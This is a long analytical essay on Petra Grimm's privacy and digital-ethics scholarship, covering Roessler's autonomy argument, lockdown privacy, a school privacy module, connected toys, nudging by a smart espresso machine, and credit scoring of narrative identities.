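# Petra Grimm on privacy, data ethics and autonomy under AI and big data

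## Why autonomy needs privacy: the argument of 2012–2014

Petra Grimm is a German media scholar and professor of media research and communication studies at Stuttgart Media University, where she founded and helps to lead the Institute for Digital Ethics. Digital ethics is the branch of applied ethics that examines conduct, values and norms in a digital society. Grimm's best-known theme in the field is privacy. She argues that people without privacy cannot lead self-determined lives. She first made this argument about social networks and later extended it to software that profiles people and to generative AI. Much of her work is with other scholars, including a book on privacy that she edited with the media scholar Oliver Zöllner in 2012. *Ende der Privatheit?* ("The End of Privacy?"), which she wrote with Hans Krah, a media scholar at the University of Passau, gave a fuller statement of the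 argument in 2014 and asked whether privacy had a future.

### The debate over an end of privacy

By then people had announced the end of privacy many times. Scott McNealy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, said in 1999 that the public had no privacy anyway and should get used to it. A "post-privacy" movement went further and recommended complete transparency. Its supporters argued that national data protection law could not bind a global internet, and that it would also fail because users were curious and loved convenience.

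Behaviour on social networks seemed to support them. Grimm and Krah cite a representative German survey of 2,739 users from 2011. About two thirds had put photographs online, 45 per cent of these with no limit on who could see them, and roughly a quarter had written about their feelings. Yet users tend to tell interviewers that privacy matters to them, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox.

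Grimm and Krah's answer is partly historical. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote their 1890 essay on the "right to be let alone" against the mass press and photography. Jürgen Habermas made a similar complaint about radio and television in 1962, and critics repeated it about the talk shows of the 1990s. Miriam Piegsa and Kai Erik Trost, introducing *Privatheit in der digitalen Gesellschaft* (2018), edited by Burk, Hennig and colleagues, call talk of a threat to privacy a constant of current privacy research. This history is some reason for calm, but only a limited one, because broadcasters put the private lives of a few chosen people on show, whereas a social network lets anyone reach an audience of millions, and the company behind it records what they do.

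The other part separates what people do from what they think. According to Grimm and Krah, students may treat a request to write their address on an attendance list as a violation of their rights and see no problem with Facebook. Facebook itself advertised with the promise of a place for personal exchange, which works only on people who want privacy. In a survey of 551 students that a Stuttgart group ran in 2011, about three quarters discussed illness and feelings with friends, yet the same subjects were largely taboo online. So people who disclose a great deal still draw lines. (Students may draw them more carefully than others do, as Grimm and Krah concede.)

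Surveys can show whether people value privacy, but Grimm and Krah say that its worth is an ethical question. They link its worth to autonomy and freedom, and through these to democracy, but they assert this link more than they argue for it, and the argument for it comes from a philosopher.

### Roessler's argument from autonomy

Beate Roessler (Rössler in German print) teaches at the University of Amsterdam. *Der Wert des Privaten* ("The Value of Privacy") is the title of both her 2001 book and a later lecture that condenses it. People call their religion, medical records, choice of clothes and flat private. Roessler argues in *Der Wert des Privaten* that these have control of access in common, and that something is private if a person is able and entitled to decide who has access to it, whether access means walking through a door or having a say in a decision.

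Roessler distinguishes three dimensions of privacy and thinks they cover every case. Informational privacy is control over who knows what about oneself. Decisional privacy is freedom from interference in one's personal decisions, such as whom to live with or what work to do. Local privacy is control over access to one's rooms and home. She sets aside an older meaning of "private", the household as the natural place of women. She accepts the feminist criticism of it and defends privacy as a claim that all persons have equally.

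Autonomy is the ability to lead one's life by reasons and wishes that are one's own and not imposed by others. Two of the three links to privacy are short. Without decisional privacy nobody could carry out the plans they had chosen. Without local privacy people would lack somewhere to withdraw, and they would lack the protected relationships in which they learn autonomy and talk over the large decisions of their lives. Informational privacy needs a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

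1. An autonomous person chooses by her own reasons.
2. When she chooses how to behave towards others, her reasons include beliefs about who is present and what they know of her.
3. Observation that she does not know about makes those beliefs false. Observation that she knows about but does not want forces her to adapt to the observer.
4. So she cannot choose autonomously in these matters without some control over access to herself.

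"Some control" is a modest requirement. Roessler asks that people control much of what others know about them and can at least estimate the rest.

The third step is open to question when the observation is secret and changes nothing. Roessler takes an example from a novel by John Barth. Joe Morgan, who prides himself on his intellect and self-command, thinks he is alone at home, marches round the room and barks orders at imaginary troops while his partner watches through the window. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, so if he never finds out, it is unclear how he has lost any freedom.

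Roessler raises this objection herself, and replies that Morgan only seemed to determine his own conduct. He acted as he did because he falsely believed nobody could see him, and he would have behaved differently had he known the truth. The damage also lasts beyond the scene, because he now presents himself to his partner with a mistaken idea of what she knows about him. Roessler says the same of a hidden camera in a public square. A woman who goes out shopping expects passers-by to notice her coat, but not a film that strangers can replay and analyse somewhere else.

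This is convincing for Morgan and less so for the shopper, who might well buy the same bread in the same coat if she knew about the camera. Roessler's fallback is that she would at least move about knowing that someone was filming her. That is true, but it changes the argument a little, because the wrong is now the shopper's lost say over how she appears to whom rather than a distorted choice. Roessler holds that having this say is part of understanding oneself as an autonomous person at all. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks of autonomy purely as the quality of one's choices.

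People often hold false beliefs about each other without any loss of privacy, as when guests politely praise a bad dinner and the host believes them. The camera case is different because the shopper was entitled to her expectation. Roessler bases that entitlement on social and legal conventions, which she says can differ greatly between cultures. The argument from autonomy therefore explains why a society needs borders around the person, but where those borders lie depends in large part on the society.

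Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew one such border in 1983, when its ruling on the national census recognised a right to informational self-determination, the right to decide how one's personal data are used. The court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of personality. Roessler quotes the judges' reasoning that people who cannot roughly tell what others know about them may be seriously inhibited in planning and deciding for themselves. Grimm and Krah cite another passage, about people who try not to stand out because they suspect that someone is recording unusual behaviour. Grimm and Krah fear a spiral of self-censorship in which citizens keep their opinions to themselves and avoid politically outspoken acquaintances. Unlike the mechanism in Morgan's living room, this one requires only the suspicion of an observer. Their prediction is empirical, but they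 support it with the court's reasoning and offer no data.

They noticed early that the right to informational self-determination has a weakness. Google defended its data collection by saying that it acted only with users' permission, but people who use none of its products still appear in the mail, contact lists and calendars of those who do, and they have given no permission. In *Privatheitsschutz als Grundrechtsproblem* (2013), the lawyer Marion Albers identifies the idea of privacy as control in this right and sees weaknesses in that form of protection.

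### A space whose borders move

Grimm and Krah's own definition of privacy starts from its borders. They published it in a 2016 handbook chapter, and Grimm quotes it at length in *Mediatisierte Privatheit in der Corona-Pandemie* ("Mediatised Privacy in the Corona Pandemic", 2021). They define privacy as a "space of meaning" (*Bedeutungsraum*) in which one or more people act, or are in some situation or state of mind or body, free from outside control to an extent that varies with history and society. The model is the house or flat, with its walls and door, but a space of meaning can also exist without walls, as when two friends talk quietly in a café.

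Media help create such spaces. A culture treats some media as fit for private matters and others as unfit, and which media count as fit changes over time. Grimm and Krah cite a 2007 study by Grimm and a colleague in which teenagers used their mobile phones to mark out a private space of their own. On this view, a new medium can shift the borders of privacy without abolishing it.

Grimm and Krah write that privacy, besides its part in autonomy and democracy, offers a retreat from social demands that people feel they cannot otherwise escape. They also describe a function that has no counterpart in Roessler, in which the private serves as a sign that something is genuine. Their example is a television documentary about Benedict XVI, *Der Papst privat* ("The Pope in Private"), which shows almost nothing private. It presents a pope who behaves the same off duty as on duty, and so assures viewers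 that he lives his role and does not merely play it. The private can serve this function well even where nobody has any control over access, and Grimm and Krah leave open whether this is still a form of privacy or the beginning of its end.

### The home in lockdown

They also hypothesized that the right to be let alone had given way to a fear of being left alone. The pandemic lockdowns of spring 2020 were a rough test of this. Grimm identified three stories about privacy in German public debate, from her own observation, not a survey. In the first, people have too much privacy, and the home stands for captivity, isolation or, at worst, family violence. In the second, people benefit from privacy because they travel less, save time and money, and arrange their days as they like. In the third, people have too little privacy because they can no longer meet friends or a possible partner when and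 where they want, and video calls do not seem to make up for it.

Roessler's dimensions of privacy help to clarify this. Local privacy changed for everyone, since the state now had a say in who could enter people's homes. Decisional privacy shrank when people lost the choice of whom to see, but it grew for some of those working from home, who gained more control over their hours. Grimm names the informational dimension without applying it, but the comedy *Drinnen* ("Inside"), one of the television series she analyses, contains a good example. Charlotte, alone in her Berlin flat, runs her job and her family by laptop and phone. She controls who knows that she wants a divorce until she accidentally reveals it to the whole family during an Easter video call.

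Grimm writes that for people who felt like prisoners at home, privacy no longer expressed autonomy and conflicted with the wish for self-determination. This seems to contradict her view that autonomy depends on privacy. She responds by returning to Kant. If autonomy means the reasonable and responsible conduct of a person who lives among others, the conflict disappears, and the protesters who demanded "freedom" without having to protect anybody were asking for something more childish than autonomy.

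This may be fair to the protesters, but not to a person shut in with a violent partner, whose wish to get out is neither selfish nor childish. Roessler's definition handles this case better. If privacy is control over access, someone who may neither leave nor invite anyone in has lost much of it, and "too much privacy" is a misleading name for confinement. In any case, the claim that autonomy needs privacy is compatible with autonomy also needing other things, including company.

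In *Ausgebremst* (roughly, "Slowed Down"), another of the series, a driving instructor named Beate is alone in her driving school and close to suicide when she starts receiving calls meant for a counselling service. Strangers confide in her, and she gives them sensible advice. These conversations make her more autonomous, and she recovers enough confidence to turn down the husband who had left her.

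### More than an individual good

Stories like Beate's fit a criticism that several German scholars have made of the whole tradition. Matzner (2018) states it in his title, *Der Wert informationeller Privatheit jenseits von Autonomie* ("The Value of Informational Privacy beyond Autonomy"). The lawyer Christoph Gusy observes that writers usually relate the value of privacy to the individual and pay less attention to its value for society, and least to its value for democracy. Paula Helm and Johannes Eichenhofer describe a "social turn" in privacy studies in their chapter for *Digitalität und Privatheit* (2019), edited by Aldenhoff, Edeler and colleagues. They start from the practical problem that online tracking has left people very little unobserved space or say over their data, so a theory that defines privacy only by these two goods has little to protect.

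Their alternative begins with relationships. People tell different things to a friend and to an employer, which keeps the two relationships distinct. Privacy in this sense makes sharing possible. Clients talk to lawyers, and addicts to fellow addicts in therapy, because what they say will stay confidential. The German constitution also protects things that nobody can do alone, such as family life and correspondence.

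At the level of personal relationships, less of this counts against Grimm than one might expect. Helm and Eichenhofer themselves call the importance of such relationships for individual autonomy obvious, and Roessler had already extended informational privacy to friends and partners. The 2016 definition goes further than Roessler's in one respect. It covers one or more persons, so a couple or a circle of friends can share a private space. It also makes the borders a social matter from the start, and the concern about self-censorship in the 2014 paper is about democracy.

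But the definition is descriptive. It identifies where a culture draws the border but gives no grounds for calling that border misplaced. If a society stopped caring who reads its members' messages, then by this definition the space of meaning would only have shrunk. To call that a loss, Grimm has to return to autonomy, and so to the individual.

Groups that software creates are harder still. Helm and Eichenhofer discuss programs that use masses of data to sort people into consumer types, some of whom may then pay higher prices. The people in such a group have never met and share no space, private or otherwise. Often they do not know that they have been grouped or that they are worse off for it.

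## Big data, connected devices and steered choices, 2015–2019

From 2015 Grimm wrote less about what people show each other on social networks and more about what companies collect and infer through big data, the gathering and linking of very large data sets to find patterns and make predictions. One problem she addressed was that people cannot object when software puts them in a group they do not know exists. She did much of this work with Oliver Zöllner and the media lawyer Tobias Keber.

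### Two books with Keber and Zöllner

Grimm, Keber and Zöllner (2015), in *Anonymität und Transparenz in der digitalen Gesellschaft* ("Anonymity and Transparency in Digital Society"), ask whether people can stay in control of their digital tools only by using a pseudonym online, and how communication can work if the speaker is anonymous. The volume documents a conference of the Stuttgart institute. The three editors wrote the introduction, and other scholars wrote the chapters.

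In the introduction, the editors argue that anonymity has value where it protects privacy and autonomy, but loses that value where people hide behind it to hurt others. They compare the internet to a half-transparent glass box in which users are easy to see, while the companies' terms and algorithms are not. Staying anonymous is also technically hard, and the editors cite a study of credit card records in which the places and times of four purchases were often enough to identify a person.

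The editors write that nobody has to use the commercial services, but anyone who rejects the terms has to stay out, and for many people Facebook has become infrastructure, like electricity and water. They conclude that the idea of users making self-determined choices looks almost void, because others can steer those choices so easily. Taken literally, this would make it pointless to teach people to choose better. The editors still want to teach them, and say that such teaching is necessary but not enough without law and political will.

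Four years later, Grimm, Keber and Zöllner (2019) published *Digitale Ethik* ("Digital Ethics"), which uses stories and case studies to introduce older school pupils, undergraduates and general readers to the ethical problems that arise in a connected world. The three wrote the opening chapter together, and Zöllner alone wrote one on the attitude people bring to the digital age.

In one story in the opening chapter, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit either a young model stepping out of her parked car or an elderly Nobel laureate crossing the road. The authors hold that if each person has a right to life, nobody can rank the two lives beyond doubt. They also point out that the car cannot bear responsibility because it is a thing, and that the programmer or company that can bear it is not there when the accident happens. They call this use of stories narrative ethics, and add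 that stories can prompt ethical reflection but cannot replace it.

### A school module on privacy

Grimm had already taken this approach into schools with klicksafe's *Ethik macht klick* (2015) ("Ethics Clicks"), a free handbook for teachers and youth workers. klicksafe is the German arm of an EU programme for internet safety. Grimm wrote the handbook with Karla Neef and Michael Waltinger from her institute and Birgit Kimmel and Stefanie Rack from klicksafe. Its first unit, on privacy and big data, is for pupils aged 14 and over and follows a "media-ethical roadmap" of seven steps:

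1. Pupils work out what "private" means to them and what privacy is for.
2. They find out who collects personal data, and how.
3. They look at what companies and authorities can do with the data.
4. They think through what follows when someone violates a person's privacy.
5. They weigh the wish for protection against other wishes, such as recognition, convenience or free services.
6. They develop an "ethos of privacy", their own account of why it deserves protection.
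7. They consider what they themselves, companies and politicians could do.

The second of the unit's five exercises takes 45 minutes. The teacher begins with a riddle in which a father asks his daughter why she has not told him that she is pregnant. Pupils try to work out how he found out, asking only yes-or-no questions. A short film then gives the solution. The American retailer Target had sent the sixteen-year-old vouchers for baby products because her purchases suggested she was pregnant, and her father had complained to the shop before he learned that she was.

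Next, the pupils receive a worksheet with eight shopping lists and write down who might have bought these things, and in what situation. One list consists of fennel tea, pretzel sticks, rusks, a *Twilight* box set and *Vogue*. The suggested answer in the teacher's notes is a young woman between 17 and 23 who follows fashion and has an upset stomach. The class names ways a shop could learn more, such as loyalty cards, prize draws and cameras, and discusses why it would want to. Pairs of pupils then look for ways to avoid being profiled, such as using several shops or blocking trackers in the browser. For homework, they run the same Google search on different devices and compare the advertisements.

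Another list on the worksheet contains a chisel, cloth gloves, a glass cutter and black work trousers. Many pupils will presumably think of a burglar, but a glazier might buy the same things. The exercise makes profiling feel easy. It could also show how easily profiling goes wrong, but only if the teacher follows an optional tip and has pupils write their own lists, because then the pupil who wrote a list can say when a guess about it is wrong.

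The mistake about the glazier is an example of classification, the first of three harms of big data that the unit covers. A company uses the behaviour of many people with similar features to predict what a person is inclined to do, then judges the person by that prediction rather than by anything they have done. Because the prediction comes from past conduct, the past is hard to leave behind. The second harm is commercialisation. Users give details of their lives in exchange for "free" services, and they agree to this before the company has decided how to use the data.

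The third harm is surveillance, for which the unit relies on the census ruling's point about self-censorship. The evidence that surveillance is hard to escape is firmer. klicksafe cites a French study of almost 370,000 internet users. It found that 69 per cent had a browsing history as distinctive as a fingerprint, and many were identifiable after visiting four websites.

Young people have a particular reason to care about privacy, because they try out roles and opinions that they may soon drop. The authors claim a right to such "experiments in living", an idea they take from John Stuart Mill, and argue that stored data interfere with it. This links privacy to autonomy in a way that Roessler's argument about observers does not, because a teenager may know who is reading her posts today and still be unable to leave them behind later.

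Konstanze Wegmann, in a notice also titled *Ethik macht klick*, described the handbook's aims and contents for readers of a media education journal without judging it. Manfred Pirner, a professor of religious education at Erlangen-Nuremberg, evaluated it in *Medienethik* (2016), a supplement for teachers with separate articles by Zöllner, Pirner and Michael Beisel. He considers the handbook very successful and likes its combination of clear explanation and usable lessons. He finds that, compared with a sequence of steps teachers of religion often use, the roadmap gives more weight to conflicts between values, leaves the individual more room to decide and largely avoids moralising.

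"Largely" seems right. Zöllner writes in the same supplement that the outcome of such a discussion is open, yet the sixth step already assumes that pupils will end up valuing privacy. A pupil who weighs everything and still prefers the free app does not quite fit the scheme. Pirner complains that religion hardly appears. The unit mentions faith only as churchgoing, although he counts belief among the most intimate things about a person. He would have pupils ask what data collectors could do with prayers people post online.

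None of these writers reports measuring the handbook's effect. Grimm and colleagues say that the institute and klicksafe had tried out this kind of teaching, but they give no results. In one exercise, the class votes on a dilemma, discusses it and votes again, which gives the teacher a rough test of whether opinions have changed. Because of the privacy paradox, a change of opinion would be weak evidence of a change in later behaviour.

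### The doll that listens

Grimm's 2018 essay *Grundlagen für eine digitale Wertekultur* ("Foundations for a Digital Culture of Values") begins with a man named Max, who has a new fitness app and has ordered a Hello Barbie for his daughter's birthday through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The doll has a microphone and a loudspeaker and connects to the internet, so a child can talk with it. A remote server stores what the child says. Her parents can retrieve the recordings, and the manufacturer, Mattel, can evaluate them for product development and advertising. The security researcher Matt Jakubowski gained access to account details, audio files and the microphone.

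Grimm sees two values at stake, informational self-determination and trust, and both matter here for people who never gave consent. Max's daughter did not accept the doll's terms, and a voice assistant also records relatives and visitors. Grimm and Krah had found the same problem with Google's appeal to its users' permission, which did not cover other people. Because the new devices sit in the living room or the nursery, they also raise a question of local privacy.

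The doll also suits Roessler's argument better than her example of the hidden camera in the square. A child chooses carefully whom to tell a secret, and she may think she is telling only a doll. If she knew her parents could play the recording, she might well say something else. Her false belief about who is listening therefore changes what she does, which is harder to show for a shopper buying bread in the square.

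### Who is responsible

Several parties could be responsible for a harm of this kind, including the parents who bought the doll, the manufacturer that decided to keep the recordings, and a stranger who breaks into the account. Grimm sets out five conditions under which people are usually responsible for a consequence: their action caused it, they foresaw it or should have foreseen it, they had the power to act, they acted voluntarily, and they could have acted differently.

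She argues that big data meets these conditions only in part. So many parties generate, process and store data that it is hard to trace a result to one of them, and hard for any of them to estimate the consequences. She also adopts a definition of big data by the researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford that includes a mythology, by which they mean the widespread belief that large data sets yield a higher form of knowledge with an aura of objectivity. This belief probably makes the problem worse, because people who take a prediction for a fact have little reason to ask who made it.

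Grimm concludes that digital ethics must develop a new concept of responsibility, but her essay does not provide one, and the old concept may still apply better than she allows. The second condition covers what people *should* have foreseen. A company that stores children's secrets for purposes it hasn't yet decided cannot foresee a particular misuse, but it can foresee that someone will be tempted to misuse them. The five conditions therefore still apply to the company. They fit users much less well because of problems with voluntariness and the lack of alternatives.

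### Resignation and three myths

In 2015 the German Institute for Trust and Security on the Internet surveyed 1,051 internet users about terms of use. According to Grimm, half of them were "resigned" and accepted the terms despite feeling uneasy. She calls this resignation systemic because individuals cannot change the conditions, and if they leave the service they lose company, recognition and comfort.

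This explanation of the privacy paradox differs from those in the school handbook, where klicksafe suggests that users may know too little about protective technology, overestimate their control over the picture they present, or have grown dependent on convenience. These are mostly failings in the user, and education might correct some of them. If Grimm is right about the resigned, they already know enough to feel uneasy, and another lesson on privacy will mainly make them feel worse. Zöllner, writing alone in *Medienethik*, describes another group that also clicks "agree", young people who cooperate gladly with their apps and often do not notice their dependence. The survey finding supports Grimm's account for about half of users at that time, and Zöllner's may apply to some of the rest.

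Grimm treats resignation as part of a larger story that society tells about digitalisation, in which digital technology brings overload, dependence and unemployment. She names this story after Pandora, whose box released evils into the world, and thinks only some of its fears are justified. For example, she is wary of a 2013 forecast that automation put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk within ten to twenty years, but she expects companies to cut standardised work.

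The rival story is that of Hermes, the god of traders, in which a country must digitalise or fall behind its competitors. Grimm objects that this story gives no purpose for the innovation. Efficiency and measurable performance become ends in themselves and spread from business into areas such as education, where teachers then neglect what can't be measured. She asks for ethical monitoring before universities use big data to track and steer their students' progress.

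Grimm herself proposes a third myth, that of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity and, in Aeschylus, also brought numbers and writing. Algorithms, big data and artificial intelligence could be a comparable gift if people use them to improve lives without sacrificing autonomy, freedom, justice or privacy. Prometheus was also a rebel, and Grimm wants his descendants to resist the "data rulers", among whom she counts Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

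The myth is attractive but settles very little. In Hesiod's version, Zeus sends Pandora as punishment for the theft of fire, so the gift and the evils come from the same event. The founder of a technology company could also easily cast himself as Prometheus. Grimm's condition that basic rights stay intact would exclude him, but that condition needs separate arguments. The 2019 book's warning that stories cannot replace reflection applies here.

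In the practical part of the essay, Grimm proposes a "digital culture of values" with four pillars. Education should promote ethical competence. Business needs leaders who are conscious of values and handle data sustainably. Research should bring ethicists and engineers together, and politicians should support technology and business models that respect values. Grimm compares the change in awareness she hopes for to the rise of environmental protection some forty years earlier.

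That comparison suggests a role for law that the pillars leave out. Environmental protection advanced through binding law as well as awareness, while the political pillar mentions only support. Grimm did support regulation. The 2015 introduction calls for it, and the school handbook encourages citizens to campaign for the EU data protection regulation, which was then still a draft. But if resignation is systemic, as she says, the pillars should include law.

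### The espresso machine

Later in the essay, Max gets up early for work on a morning in the future and wants his usual espresso, but his coffee machine has data from his health app showing that his blood pressure is too high. Grimm considers two designs. In the first, the machine will not make anything with caffeine and offers decaffeinated espresso instead. She calls this paternalistic because the machine dictates how Max should behave. In the second, which she calls the "partnership model", the machine informs Max about his blood pressure and lets him decide. He can still act autonomously, although he may make the wrong choice.

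A third design would fall between these two. The machine would select decaffeinated espresso on such mornings, and Max could press another button to get the ordinary kind. This is a nudge, which steers a choice by how the options are presented without removing any of them. Max can still have either drink, as in the partnership model, but the design starts from someone else's view of what is good for him, as the refusal does.

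Grimm does not use the word "nudging" in her essay. She comes closest in the 2015 introduction, a joint text, which remarks that others can easily steer users' choices. Her position on the default has to be inferred from her account of autonomy. She quotes Roessler's definition and proposes adding that technological systems and their operators must not impose reasons and wishes on a person either.

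Defenders of the default can reply that it imposes nothing, since Max can override it with one more press of a button. They can also claim that it may serve his own wishes. DataEthics' *Ethical Design Nudging Supports Autonomy and Transparency* argues that people sometimes choose against their preferences, and that a nudge can then bring their behaviour into line with their intentions, provided its designers support autonomy and transparency. If Max has resolved to drink less coffee but is still half asleep, the default serves his resolution better than his own choice would.

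The first reply is weaker than it looks. Half of German users accepted terms of use with an uneasy feeling, even though they were also free to decline and leave. Grimm's point about resignation was that an available option can be too burdensome to be of use. The defence therefore has to show that the other option is practical as well as available. This is easy to show for the espresso machine. It would be harder if Max's health insurer supplied the machine and lowered his premium on days when he drank decaf, though the insurer would then be changing the price of the options as well as their presentation.

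Suppose Max could easily press the other button but does not notice the default. He drinks decaffeinated espresso and believes it is the usual kind. Nobody has forced him, so Grimm's addition, read literally, does not forbid this. The older part of the definition does, because Max is acting on the operator's reason and has none of his own for drinking decaffeinated coffee. If he notices the default, knows why the machine selected it and lets it stand, the choice is his again. The default is therefore compatible with her account of autonomy if the machine displays what it has done, or if Max asked for the setting himself. Either design is close to partnership.

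Grimm could hardly reject all defaults, since the school handbook she co-wrote demands default settings that protect users who know little about computers. These settings rely on inertia, as the decaffeinated espresso does, and most people will never change them. But they keep data away from the operator and leave later decisions to users, whereas the coffee default makes a decision about Max's health for him. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, though it concerns what the steering is for and who gains from it, not whether there is a default.

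The partnership model also involves steering. Reisch (2020) counts reminders, feedback, wording, colour and the order of options among the tools of digital nudging. By that standard, a message about Max's blood pressure as he reaches for his cup is already a nudge, and a red warning steers him more than a small grey number. Reisch holds that the ethical assessment will always depend on the case, an approach that fits the espresso machine better than a distinction between paternalism and partnership.

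Both of Grimm's designs, and the default between them, also require a kitchen appliance to receive a medical reading. The partnership model protects Max's decisional privacy only after he has given up some informational privacy. Grimm does not say whether Max chose to connect the app to the machine or clicked through terms that made him uneasy.

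## Profiles, scores and control over one's own story, 2020–2024

For *Werte, Ängste, Hoffnungen* ("Values, Fears, Hopes"), Grimm, Müller and Trost (2021) asked people to tell stories about digital technology to learn how they experience it in their own lives. The researchers spoke individually with people from four social milieus: career-minded professionals, liberal academics, the established middle class and traditional workers. They also held group conversations in five settings, including a rural area, the upper years of a grammar school and the skilled trades. Then they examined how the speakers built their stories and what digitalisation meant in them.

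Grimm reports the main result in *Digitale Ethik und die zentralen Leitmotive Sinn, Identität und Verbundenheit* (2024) ("Digital Ethics and the Central Motifs of Meaning, Identity and Connectedness"), her single-author chapter in the open-access volume *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik*. At work, people mostly saw digitalisation as a blessing, meaning that it was useful and efficient. In private life they tended to see it as a curse, and they spoke of losing honesty, reliability and privacy. Speed helps in the office, but on WhatsApp it becomes a pressure to be reachable and to answer at once. Grimm's explanation is that economic values such as efficiency and performance have spread into private life, where they do not belong. Many participants, both young and old, were also nostalgic for the time before digital media. Grimm, Pechlaner and Zöllner call this finding surprising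 in *Medien – Ethik – Digitalisierung*.

The 2021 study describes six conflicts of values, including convenience against privacy and effectiveness against self-determination. Some participants weighed such conflicts case by case. Others had given up, and one excerpt is titled "I have accepted that you no longer have any control". That sounds much like the resignation over terms of use in the 2015 survey.

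Conversations of this kind can show that one person holds both views, and why, but not how many Germans do, because the participants are not a random sample. Nor can they show that phones cause the stress, only that people blame them for it. The method may also favour complaints, since there is little to tell about a successful video call with a grandchild. Another German interview study, *Lust auf Zukunft?* ("Looking Forward to the Future?"), stresses that people are not frozen with fear of digitalisation and are struggling for a good outcome. The two results are compatible but give rather different impressions of the national mood.

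### How much users can do

One response to the harms of digital technology at home is to teach people better habits. Grimm places this under what she calls ethics *in* the digital, which covers users' duties to treat each other decently online and to give themselves some protection against data loss, constant communication and addiction. Ethics *of* the digital concerns the politicians and owners of platforms and infrastructure who set the conditions, and how the technology's design affects its users.

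Grimm warns against putting too much responsibility on users, and observes that internet companies like to answer criticism by calling for more media literacy. Users control only a small part of what happens, she argues, because platform companies decide how data flow and what to use them for. She quotes the American law professor Woodrow Hartzog: "We can only click on the button that we are provided." Media literacy does not help users get a privacy setting that the company has not built.

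According to Grimm, people can protect their privacy consistently only if they do without the digital infrastructure, have the skill to get round it, or live under different rules. She therefore puts value-based design, active regulation of data and enforcement of the law before the teaching of users. This gives binding law the place it lacked in her essay of 2018. (Design that takes values into account from the start is her main subject in later work, as is the risk that firms use ethics as decoration.)

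Users still have duties, in Grimm's view. She wants them to take an interest in products that use little data, such as the messenger Signal or the browser Firefox. Switching to Signal does little for a person's privacy while their friends and employers use other services, but it gives such products a market.

### Stories that others write

Grimm's argument about profiling starts from narrative identity, a person's identity as formed by the stories that they and others tell about them. On social networks, users have to tell such stories to fill their profile pages. Other users' responses can help people become who they want to be, as when users support someone's coming-out by sharing their own good experiences. Responses can also do harm, as when followers encourage an anorexic girl in her illness.

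Companies read these stories too. Grimm names the American lenders ZestFinance, LendUp and Earnest, which use people's purchases, browsing and social media posts to predict whether they will repay a loan. Suppose Anna applies to such a lender. Its software has records of earlier borrowers, including their online behaviour and whether they repaid. It finds the borrowers most like Anna and calculates an 88 per cent probability that she will repay. The lender requires 90 per cent, so it refuses her. For the past month Anna has been reading debt advice websites because her brother is in trouble, but the software has no data on why she visited them.

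In Grimm's terms, the lender has written a story about Anna that differs from her own, and she is refused a loan because of the difference. For the same reason, a bank could cancel a credit card or grant a loan only on worse terms. Data protection therefore matters for who a person can be, as well as for what others know. Grimm cites the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which warned in 2019 that fixed profiles can make it harder for people to change their identity and start again. The school handbook's "experiments in living" were based on a similar idea.

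Grimm's description of a score as a story suits the way scores are used, though it describes their calculation poorly. Strictly speaking, Anna's figure of 88 per cent only describes how often people with similar records have paid; it has no plot and makes no claim about her character. But recipients rarely read it that way. Krämer, head of the private-sector department at Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority, writes in the guide *Scoring* (2021) that banks treat a rating such as "moderately creditworthy" as a fact beyond question and usually refuse the loan.

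One of Krämer's examples fits Grimm's theory even better, because someone else literally tells a story about a man and a credit agency turns it into a number. A divorced woman writes online that her former husband pays her only 600 euros a month although he earns more than 10,000, knowing this is false. If the agency copies the claim into his score without checking it or giving him a chance to correct it, it is liable for the damage.

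Grimm also draws on Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher of technology. He holds that moral autonomy includes deciding how to define and present oneself morally without pressure from other people's norms. He argues that statistics cannot capture the complexity of a person's moral attitudes, and that collected data do not show how a person's moral life develops. Grimm concludes that analysts cannot grasp the full range of meaning in narrative identities with their present methods.

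A lender can reply that it only wants to know whether Anna will pay, and for that it may not matter whether she has become more generous since her twenties. This reply works less well for someone who used to run up debts and has stopped, because the lender then needs to know about that change. Data protection law deals with this case rather crudely, through deadlines. In another of Krämer's examples, a Herr Lohse paid late for 500 jars of mustard. Because he has since settled the bill, the agency must delete the entry after three years, and nobody has to judge whether he has changed.

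Van den Hoven's objection also depends on how good the analysis is. Software that reads everything Anna writes might well find the brother. It would then describe her more accurately, but she would have even less say over who knows what about her family. Better analysis can therefore weaken the objection from inaccuracy while strengthening the objection from lost control, and Grimm's theory of privacy needs the second objection.

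### When there is no story to read

People who reveal little can also suffer for it. Grimm's example is a credit agency in Baden-Württemberg, which the state's data protection commissioner, Stefan Brink, investigated after many complaints. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Wenn ich keine Daten über dich finde, bist du nicht kreditwürdig* (2020) ("If I Find No Data on You, You Are Not Creditworthy") reports that the agency gave a business only a qualified positive rating when it had no company or financial figures, on the ground that "good" would be too risky. Lenders usually follow such recommendations, and they could easily have assumed that the business had failed to pay its bills. Brink formally warned the agency and charged it a fee.

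Grimm fears that if this became normal, the right to privacy would exist only on paper, because anyone who guards their data or avoids social media could expect a bad score. The case supports a narrower concern. The agency lacked business figures, nobody lost a loan for not having an Instagram account, and the commissioner stopped the practice under existing law. But the agency did treat missing information as a reason for caution, and Grimm's fear rests on the same mechanism.

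Grimm derives two rights from these cases. The first is a right to control one's own identity narrative, which she thinks is hardly possible without limits on collecting and analysing private data. The second is a right to "information-poor" identity narratives, meaning that people who reveal little about themselves online should suffer no disadvantage, for example in loans or insurance premiums. She also demands protection against identity theft, in which someone else tells the victim's story in their name.

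Taken literally, the first right is too strong. If identity consists partly of what others say about a person, nobody can control all of it, and an unpaid supplier also has a true story to tell. Roessler's more modest requirement of "some control" is easier to defend. In scoring, it would mean that Anna could find out what the lender's story is based on, correct what is false, and keep some parts of her life out of it.

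Krämer's guide shows that the second right already had some basis in data protection law. A person may refuse to answer a credit agency's questions, and the agency must not hold this against them. If it knows too little, it has to admit that it cannot calculate a meaningful score. Krämer discusses the case of a Herr Winkelmann, who is 56 and has high blood pressure. An agency has received three enquiries about him in a year, and a psychologist has moved into the flat he shares with his mother. The agency may not process his blood pressure, because it is health data. The new flatmate has no bearing on whether he pays his bills, and the enquiries reflect other people's decisions. Only his age remains, which is too little to calculate a score.

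### What a lender needs to know

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, says in an information sheet that credit checks protect lenders from losses and can keep borrowers from taking on too much debt. Krämer accepts both purposes as legitimate and adds a third, fair competition.

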